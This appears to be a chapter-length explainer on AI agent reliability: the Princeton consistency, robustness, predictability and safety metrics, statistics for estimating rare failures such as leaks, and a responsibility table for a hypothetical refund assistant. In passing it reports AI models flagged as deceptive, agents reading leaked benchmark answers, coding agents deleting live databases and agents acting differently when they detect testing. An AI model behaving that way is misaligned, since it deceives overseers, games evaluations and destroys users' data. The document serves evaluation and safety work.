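Suppose two versions of the refund assistant each get 70 of 100 conversations right:

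| Version | Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Varied | 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A shop that chose by calibration alone would wrongly pick the uniform version. That version is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to choose which cases to check. With the varied version, which is less well calibrated, the shop could avoid all 30 mistakes by sending every case with confidence below 50% to staff.

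The Brier metric is better for this comparison, and the Princeton team uses it alone as its summary of predictability. But it also rises with accuracy. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence every time gives no sign of which answers are wrong, yet it scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues got these confidence figures by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Other methods inspect the model's internal calculations or train a separate predictor, but customers who use leading models through ordinary interfaces usually cannot see those calculations. The shop can also ask for a rating, but it should do so before the assistant pays, because a low rating afterwards can only prompt staff to try to recover the money.

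### Safety and the overall score

The remaining two metrics concern violations of rules set in advance, such as protecting other customers' data. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity looks only at the tasks with violations: it takes the weight of the worst one in each, averages those weights and subtracts the average from 1. A high harm-severity score therefore means mild violations. The team combines the two in a standard risk calculation, frequency times severity:

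safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally, and robustness weights its three parts equally. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other weights may suit other jobs. For instance, someone who uses an agent for brainstorming wants different ideas each time and could leave consistency out of the score.

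The Princeton team leaves safety out of the average and treats it as a limit, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset violations. Suppose the refund assistant reveals another customer's details in 1% of conversations, or 10,000 times in a million, and commits no other violation. If the shop gives each leak the maximum weight of 1, the safety score is 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of an average, the leaks would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would cancel that loss.

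A safety score of 0.99 still looks reassuring when it is reported separately. The severity scale also affects the score more than the formula suggests. The team instructed its judge, GPT-4o, to rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, under the heading "high", but then treated scores in that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5. With that weight, the leaky assistant would score 0.995. A count of leaks would be easier to understand than either score.

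### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. The protocol called for five runs of every task, along with the paraphrases, format changes and faults.

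The team set the models' temperature to zero where possible, which stops them from choosing words at random, but results still varied. Rounding in a server's arithmetic can depend on how many other requests it is handling, and a tiny difference early in a task can change the steps the agent takes later. Products often use a higher temperature, so they may be less consistent than these results suggest.

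Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench's small toolset and fixed procedures make steady behaviour easier, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Consistency improved least. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and their choice of actions varied less between runs than the order of those actions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that smaller models consistently fail the same tasks. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent was right 12.9% of the time but tied for the highest outcome consistency score, 0.84, with three agents that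 were right 69% to 79% of the time.

Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and format changes. Their scores varied much more on paraphrased tasks. The leading models lost little accuracy on reworded τ-bench tasks, but several models' accuracy dropped sharply on GAIA. If an agent slightly misreads a GAIA task, it can start with the wrong web search, and later steps build on the mistake. The refund assistant may have the same difficulty when customers describe unusual problems in their own words.

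Newer models were better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones. For most models, skipping the τ-bench tasks they were least confident about left accuracy on the remaining tasks no better than skipping tasks at random, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is discouraging for a shop that hopes to let its assistant decide which claims to hand over.

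Safety also improved, with far fewer violations among recent leading models. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

Readers can check some of these trends more closely on the dashboard's pages for individual models. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers a small model from March 2024. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover OpenAI models from December 2025 and April 2026.

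| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier metric | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

These figures fit three runs of each task, although the paper specifies five. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, equals 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks. With three runs, the consistency scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. A difference of one task is too small to establish a trend. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect prompt robustness shows the weakness of the ratio, since rewording can hardly lower the accuracy of an agent that already fails four times out of five.

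The change in predictability is larger, but a model can score well on the Brier metric by reporting the same confidence every time. GPT-5.2 would have scored 0.76 by always reporting 60%, more than the 0.695 it earned. GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.84 by always reporting 80%, almost exactly its actual score. GPT-5.5 seems to have learned roughly how often it succeeds, which GPT-5.2 had not. It is also better at telling its successes from its failures, reporting higher confidence in the success 72% of the time when given one of each. That would help the shop choose which cases to check first, but many of the mistakes would still get through.

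GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2 on safety. The compliance figures correspond to violations in 5 of 78 conversations for GPT-5.5 and 4 of 78 for GPT-5.2, and again the difference could easily be chance. The average weight was above 0.5 for each model, so at least one violation by each must have counted as high severity. The shop would want to read those nine conversations before letting either model pay refunds.

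Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The model's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60, which means it passed on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 40% to 60% of the questions.

### Limits of the experiment

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are very few. The team also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and guides its steps, and a different one could change the results considerably. While auditing the GAIA scaffold, the team found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Such a failure raises outcome consistency because it happens on every run, even though the model didn't cause it. The team fixed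 the problem before publishing the final results.

The same audit found that some task files held the correct answer in a directory the agent could open, and that agents visited websites with copies of the benchmark. Princeton removed the answers from the files and blocked common sites. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgements of each conversation, which may themselves be inconsistent. The team plans to compare them with human judgements.

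Engineers would also object to the word "reliability", which they usually define as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that they do not measure this. There is no agreed definition of failure for agents in general, and nobody can list all the web pages, tools and requests that agents will meet. The team offers its metrics as a practical start while researchers work on those definitions, and points out that software engineers counted defects long before they had mature theories of reliability.

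Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the intended users and conditions, and documented evidence. They also count unsound reasoning as a failure even when the answer is correct. An assistant that invented a policy rule and happened to pay the right refund would fail by their standard, though it could pass a test that checked only the payment record. They would count the assistant's behaviour as reliable if it recognised that it lacked the necessary information and passed the case to staff.

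This stricter approach is practical for the shop because its assistant has one job. The shop can state which products, languages and refund policy version its results cover. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the prompt, policy, model or tools change, since the old results may no longer apply. Listing these conditions would be much harder for a general-purpose agent that can visit any website, and the Princeton metrics may be the best available for now.

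### Whether greater capability makes these metrics redundant

A system that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can report 100% confidence and be right every time. Some might conclude that developers should focus on making models more capable and let reliability follow.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They agree that it holds at perfect accuracy, but argue that current models are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify and block, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

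The tested models are old by the standards of late 2026. As of late November, Princeton's dashboard had no results for any model released after May, so it is unclear whether newer models are more consistent. They still fail often on hard tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 45.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These figures measure accuracy, not consistency, but they leave plenty of room for inconsistent failures.

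The argument about ever harder benchmarks is less convincing for the shop, because refund claims do not get harder when researchers write a new benchmark. A future assistant might get 99% of the claims right, and the objection would then have some force. Outcome consistency could not fall below 0.96 and pass^8 would have to be between 92% and 99%, so the shop would learn little from repeated runs.

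The other metrics would remain more useful. An accuracy of 99% on the shop's test conversations does not guarantee 99% when customers phrase their requests differently. Even 99% accuracy would leave 10,000 mistakes in a million conversations a year. The shop would still need to know whether the assistant's confidence was low in those cases before it acted, and whether the mistakes were needless handovers or leaks of customers' addresses.

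## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the shop runs 10,000 test conversations and the invented refund assistant never reveals another customer's details. Even with this perfect result, the assistant could still leak details many times in later conversations. The leak imagined earlier, which occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, would not appear in about 90% of tests this size.

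### The rule of three

To see how much room is left, we can ask how high the failure probability p could be before a clean test became surprising. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

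p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If a shop tests 10,000 conversations and finds no leaks, the bound is 0.0003, so it can't rule out 300 leaks in a year of a million conversations.

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
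| 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 |

The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds. For example, if the shop looked for five kinds of serious failure in the same 10,000 conversations and found none, the bound on their total would still be 300, because the total observed was also zero. Adding five separate bounds of 300 would give 1,500. Comparing a bound with an estimate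 also can't show which of two assistants is safer. An assistant with no leaks in 1,000 trials has an upper bound of 3,000 per million, while one with a single leak in 10,000 trials has an estimated rate of 100 per million.

A test that shows no failures is also a poor way to find out whether a repair worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures before or after the training. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had made the failure rarer.

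Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 trials, a million trials yield about ten failures and an error of around 32%. Ten million trials, the number calculated in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reduce the error to 10%.

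AI companies still mostly measure failures by counting them in test runs. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of its o1 model on about 100,000 synthetic prompts, in which a monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. They also cite a study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini. By the rule of three, the second result is compatible with up to about 1,070 cases per million runs.

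### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

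They asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. If she started with no view about the failure rate, the chance that the program survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, she would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

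The same formula applies to the refund assistant if we count conversations instead of hours. After 10,000 tests without a leak, there is a 50% chance of a leak within the next 10,000 conversations, which the shop would handle in less than four days. The chance of a whole year without a leak is about 1%. These odds agree with the rule of three, because the same starting assumption implies a 5% chance that the true leak rate is above 300 per million conversations.

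An observer with good reason to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini found that to conclude that a program had even odds of lasting a million hours after testing it for only a thousand, she would essentially have to believe it before the test began. They considered several grounds for such a belief, including a good record with similar products. Even if a development method had succeeded in all n earlier projects, an observer who began with no view of it should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes.

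Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 16 months. They thought the exception irrelevant to flight control, but it does apply to the refund assistant, because simulated customers don't need time to type and the shop can run many conversations at once. If each conversation cost five cents (an invented figure), the 300,000 needed for a bound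 of ten leaks per million would cost $15,000. A careful shop might well pay that. It would be harder to make the conversations realistic and check them all for leaks.

Ordinary software gets more reliable as programmers fix its faults, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that only another long run without failures can show that a repair introduced no new fault. This is a bigger problem for language models, which developers repair by retraining. If the developer retrains the model behind the refund assistant, the shop's 10,000 clean conversations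 came from a model it no longer uses.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Testers can learn more by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a failure, even if its first answer was fine. This is the per-prompt failure probability, p, the chance that one given input produces the unwanted behaviour when the system answers it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the prompts with the highest p in a small test to forecast how high p will go in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

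1. Draw a random set of prompts, such as 1,000, from the kind of use that the system will face.
2. Have the model answer each prompt many times. The share of answers that fail is an estimate of p for that prompt.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate S, the fraction of all the prompts that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
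5. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from the line.) Then convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the highest p that the shop can expect among 100 prompts is 0.001, and among 1,000 prompts it is 0.01. Two points are enough to draw a line, although the real method uses ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by about 0.41, which is the same as multiplying −log p by two thirds:

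| Number of prompts | −log p | Score ψ | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 (forecast) |

In a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each, the shop would probably have seen no failures. Yet it should expect one prompt among 100,000 to make the assistant fail about one time in eight. The score also keeps the forecast for p below 1. If p kept rising tenfold, it would reach 1 at 100,000 prompts and then exceed it.

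The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect a Gumbel, but they mostly assume it and check whether the forecasts are right.

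Their main experiment used prompts designed to get Claude models to reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In another experiment, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, the forecasts were too low 23.9% of the time.

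Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, which is already a generous margin. The average error in the main experiment was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio often meant a small absolute difference. Jones and colleagues worry most about forecasts that are too low, because these give developers false confidence. Forecasts were too low in one case out of three, which is a good reason not to use them as guarantees.

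The shop also can't use the riskiest prompt alone to estimate how many failures to expect. It has to add up p over all its conversations. The line above covers only the riskiest 1% of prompts, which would produce roughly 50 failures in a million conversations. About 40 of those would come from prompts that fail less than 5% of the time, because such prompts are much more common than the worst ones. The other 990,000 prompts each have a p below 0.001, so together they could produce up to 990 more failures. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

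Repeated sampling can require many answers. If a prompt has a p of 0.001, then 1,000 answers will show no failure 37% of the time, and measuring p properly might take 10,000. For 1,000 prompts, that is ten million answers. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues used the model's own word probabilities in most of their experiments to calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer. This method misses answers that give the same information in other words. They also tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 10,000 prompts and at least 100 answers to each, and those forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

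### Importance sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss by checking only a single answer. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 answers at random.

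| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they used importance sampling. The tester draws answers from a variant of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the variant's bad behaviour. The estimate is

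p ≈ (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of answers, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give answer xᵢ, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the variant would. The last term, h(xᵢ), is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the variant gives 500 answers and 100 of them are failures. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely than the variant to give each of those failures, each has a weight of 1/2,000. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 0.0001. At that rate, a sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

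Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, enough to expect about one failure at that rate. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are too low to confirm with any practical number of answers. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to run it.

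The formula is correct on average if the variant can produce every failure that the original can. But in a sample of practical size, the variant may never produce some of them. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on programming tasks where the model could fail in several ways. When the variant's sample included nearly all the forms of failure that the original produced, the reweighted estimate was usually within a factor of 1.6 of a direct count. In one case where the sample included none of them, the estimate was about 77 times too low. In a different case, the estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure appeared by chance and carried a very large weight.

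Reichherzer and colleagues' own method extrapolates from the variant's failure rate instead of reweighting, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. However, it relies on the failure rate changing steadily between the variant and the original. Testers also cannot easily tell which method to trust, because only a large direct count reveals the forms of failure that the variant missed. Reichherzer and colleagues add that the variants Angell and colleagues used might miss fewer of these forms.

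In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a variant. They pause the model partway through its answers, group the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure, and copy the riskier ones while dropping some of the others. Suppose 4 of 100 unfinished answers look risky. The tester could continue 50 copies from the risky group and 50 from the rest. The risky copies together still represent only 4% of the probability, so each has a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008. If five of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.004. Misjudging which answers are risky makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

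Testers can also sample failure-prone inputs more often and correct the estimate for the oversampling, which requires no access to the model's weights. Kim and colleagues used school mathematics problems with about 100,000 versions each and found that failures clustered on a few versions. In one problem, about 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By oversampling such versions, they needed up to 156 times fewer answers to estimate the failure rate.

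The shop could try something similar. Suppose gifts make up 1% of its conversations, and staff suspect that most leaks involve them, because the buyer and the recipient have different addresses. The shop tests 5,000 gift conversations and 5,000 others, and finds five leaks, all involving gifts. The estimated overall rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or ten leaks per million conversations. But by the rule of three, the leak rate in the other 99% could still be as high as 0.0006, which would add nearly 600 leaks per million conversations. The shop has learned a lot about gifts, but less about other conversations than it would have from an ordinary test of 10,000. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing some ordinary random inputs into their samples.

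### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume the test is a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another, and language models can be sensitive to very small changes in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

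If 5% of the shop's customers write in a way that the test left out, and the assistant fails 1% of them, they alone account for 500 failures in a million conversations. The bound of 300 would be wrong even though the shop's arithmetic was correct. Customers who want to cheat the assistant are a worse problem, because they will keep rewording a request until it works. Jones and colleagues did not study changes between test and deployment, or attackers who adapt.

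The trials must also be independent. Suppose the shop made its 10,000 conversations by changing the names and prices in 100 templates. If all the versions of a template pass or fail together, the shop has in effect run only 100 trials, and its upper bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures per million. The effective number of trials will usually be between 100 and 10,000. Running the same prompt 10,000 times has a similar drawback, since it measures only how consistently the assistant responds to that prompt.

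The estimate also depends on how well the checker recognises failures. If the shop's checker misses half of all leaks, the bound doubles to 600 per million. The shop can measure the share missed by planting fake leaks in some of the records and counting how many the checker finds. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of prompts if it checked 10,000 harmless answers to each. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found could therefore come from errors by their judge, another language model, which they acknowledge is fallible. The shop's staff can catch false alarms by reading every flagged conversation, but they won't find the leaks that the checker missed.

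The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the expected number of queries. It does this under three definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds other answers where the model should have refused, and the third adds gibberish. A test that finds no leaks puts no bound on a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for. Keeping the full records helps, because the shop can search them again when it learns of a new kind. The samples that Liu and colleagues collect can be reused in the same way, but a variant chosen to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce another.

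### Agents on long tasks

These assumptions are hardest to meet for agents that work for hours, such as the coding agents that deleted live databases. An agent's situation depends on what it has already done and on how websites, tools and people responded, so two runs that begin with the same instruction may soon have little in common. The opening instruction still has a per-prompt failure probability, but it averages over everything that might happen afterwards. A test environment without slow servers or confusing error messages may omit the conditions that lead to failure.

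The steps within a task are not independent, because one early misunderstanding can affect every later step. If the steps were independent, an agent that takes 1,000 steps per task and has a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious failure at each would fail in about 1% of its tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks without a failure should count tasks rather than steps, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% per task. Counting a million separate steps would give a bound of three failures per million steps, which the test does not support. Lowering the bound to 0.03% per task would take 10,000 tasks without a failure. If each task lasts eight hours, that is 80,000 hours of running time, or about nine years if the tester runs them one after another.

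Importance sampling helps less with longer conversations than with single answers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, with models that do not reason at length before answering. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the ratios from every turn to get the weight, so small differences compound. If the ratio at each of 50 turns could be either 0.9 or 1.1, the largest possible weight would be more than 20,000 times the smallest, and a few runs could dominate the estimate. The formula also needs a realistic model of how the user responds to each answer.

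An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as the earlier experiments on graders suggest. More trials of the same kind cannot correct for this, because the failures would occur only outside the test. The refund assistant is an easier case than a coding agent because its conversations are short and it has few tools. The shop can reasonably use the bound of 300 leaks per million for conversations like those it tested, as long as the model, the tools and the refund policy stay the same.

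## Naming who answers for a failure before it happens

Even after 10,000 test conversations without a leak, the shop can't rule out 300 leaks a year. Nobody can predict which customers they would affect, but the shop can decide in advance who will have to explain, correct and pay for a leak.

The political scientist Mark Bovens uses the word "forum" for whoever can judge an explanation and impose consequences. The forum might be a manager, a regulator, a journalist or the people harmed. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) turn Bovens's description of accountability into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Someone who promises that "the shop takes responsibility for its assistant" has answered only the first question.

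### Listing the parties and what each can do

The first step is to list everyone whose choices can cause, prevent or limit a failure. For the hypothetical refund assistant, these are the model's developer, the shop that deploys it, the payment company whose tool sends the money, the employees who oversee decisions, and the customers.

A shop that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own brand could be both a deployer and a provider under the EU's AI Act, so some of a provider's legal duties may fall on the shop rather than the model company. The Act, as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), defines a deployer as a party that uses an AI system "under its authority". A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose, according to *Distinguishing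 Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

The second step is to write down what each party can foresee, control and afford. Ability to pay matters because a duty to compensate customers is worth little if the party that owes it has no money.

| Party | Can foresee | Can control | Can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's general weaknesses | Training, updates and withdrawal of the model | Large claims |
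| Shop | Its refund policy, its customers and their unusual claims | The assistant's instructions, permissions, spending limit and launch | Wrong refunds, but perhaps not a major data breach |
| Payment company | Outages and duplicate payments | Confirmation steps and reversals | Losses from its own faults |
| Overseeing employee | What the case file shows | The cases that reach her | Almost nothing |
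| Customer | The facts of their own claim | What they write, and whether they complain | Sometimes not even a late refund |

No party in this table has all the relevant information. Users at the end of the supply chain know best how they will use an AI system, but they may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools. Some of the duties must therefore be to pass on information.

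### The responsibility table

The third step is to give each duty an owner, and the fourth is to state whom that owner answers to and what happens if she neglects the duty. Singapore's official framework for AI agents advises tying each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. A named person is safer than a department, whose members may each assume that a colleague is handling the problem.

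The owner also needs enough power to do the job. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountable people must have both discretion and something to lose. An invented table for the refund assistant might look like this, with a person's name beside each job title:

| Duty | Owner | Power she needs | Answers to | Consequence of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
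| Decide on the launch and the spending limit | Managing director | To refuse or delay the launch | The board | Loss of bonus, or dismissal |
| Keep the tests and refund policy current | Head of customer service | Staff time and access to live records | Managing director | Loss of authority over the assistant |
| Restrict what the assistant can see and do | Head of IT, with a deputy at night | To change permissions and switch the assistant off | Managing director | Disciplinary review |
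| Check refunds above $200 | Two reviewers | Time, the full order record and the right to refuse | Head of customer service | Retraining, or removal from the role |
| Announce model changes and known faults | The developer's account manager | Advance access to release plans | The shop, under the contract | The developer returns fees, and the shop may leave |
| Confirm unusual payments and reverse wrong ones | The payment company's operations manager | To block and reverse payments | The shop, under the contract | The company covers the loss |
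| Tell affected customers, correct decisions and pay compensation | Head of customer service | A budget | Customers, and regulators where the law requires | Complaints or legal claims against the shop |

Customers have no duties in this table, though they can help by reporting mistakes.

Such a table is much harder to draw up after a failure. If nobody built a switch or kept records, the head of IT cannot use them once addresses have leaked. Before signing a contract, the shop can ask for notice of changes and go elsewhere if the developer refuses. After signing, the developer has little reason to accept a new duty. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes many weaknesses in AI governance to people treating it as an afterthought.

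An early decision also narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, in which nobody could foresee or control the particular failure. The head of IT cannot predict which conversation will leak an address, but she has agreed to restrict the assistant's access to addresses and can explain how she did it. If she did it well, she may deserve no blame for a leak, though the shop would still have to help the customer.

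### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated them for systems that learn from data. All four could easily arise in the week after the refund assistant leaks an address.

Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" is that so many people contribute to a computer system that it may be unclear whose choice caused a harm. In machine learning, they include the people who define the task, collect the data, train the model, choose the best version and monitor it. Many products also start from another company's general-purpose model. If the developer never said what its model was unsuitable for and the company using it never asked, each can blame the other. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

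The second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs" and treating bugs as a natural hazard. This excuse is more believable for AI because some of its errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers could dismiss any missed cancer as one of the errors they expected.

The shop could misuse its own test results in the same way. An upper bound of 300 leaks per million conversations does not make that many leaks acceptable. The managing director should still have to explain why she thought the bound was low enough to launch.

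People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a part in the death but has no intentions. Chatbots make this mistake more tempting because they can apologise, as Replit's agent did. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) recounts how the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity".

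The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while using their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. They may also cite trade secrets when they refuse outside audits.

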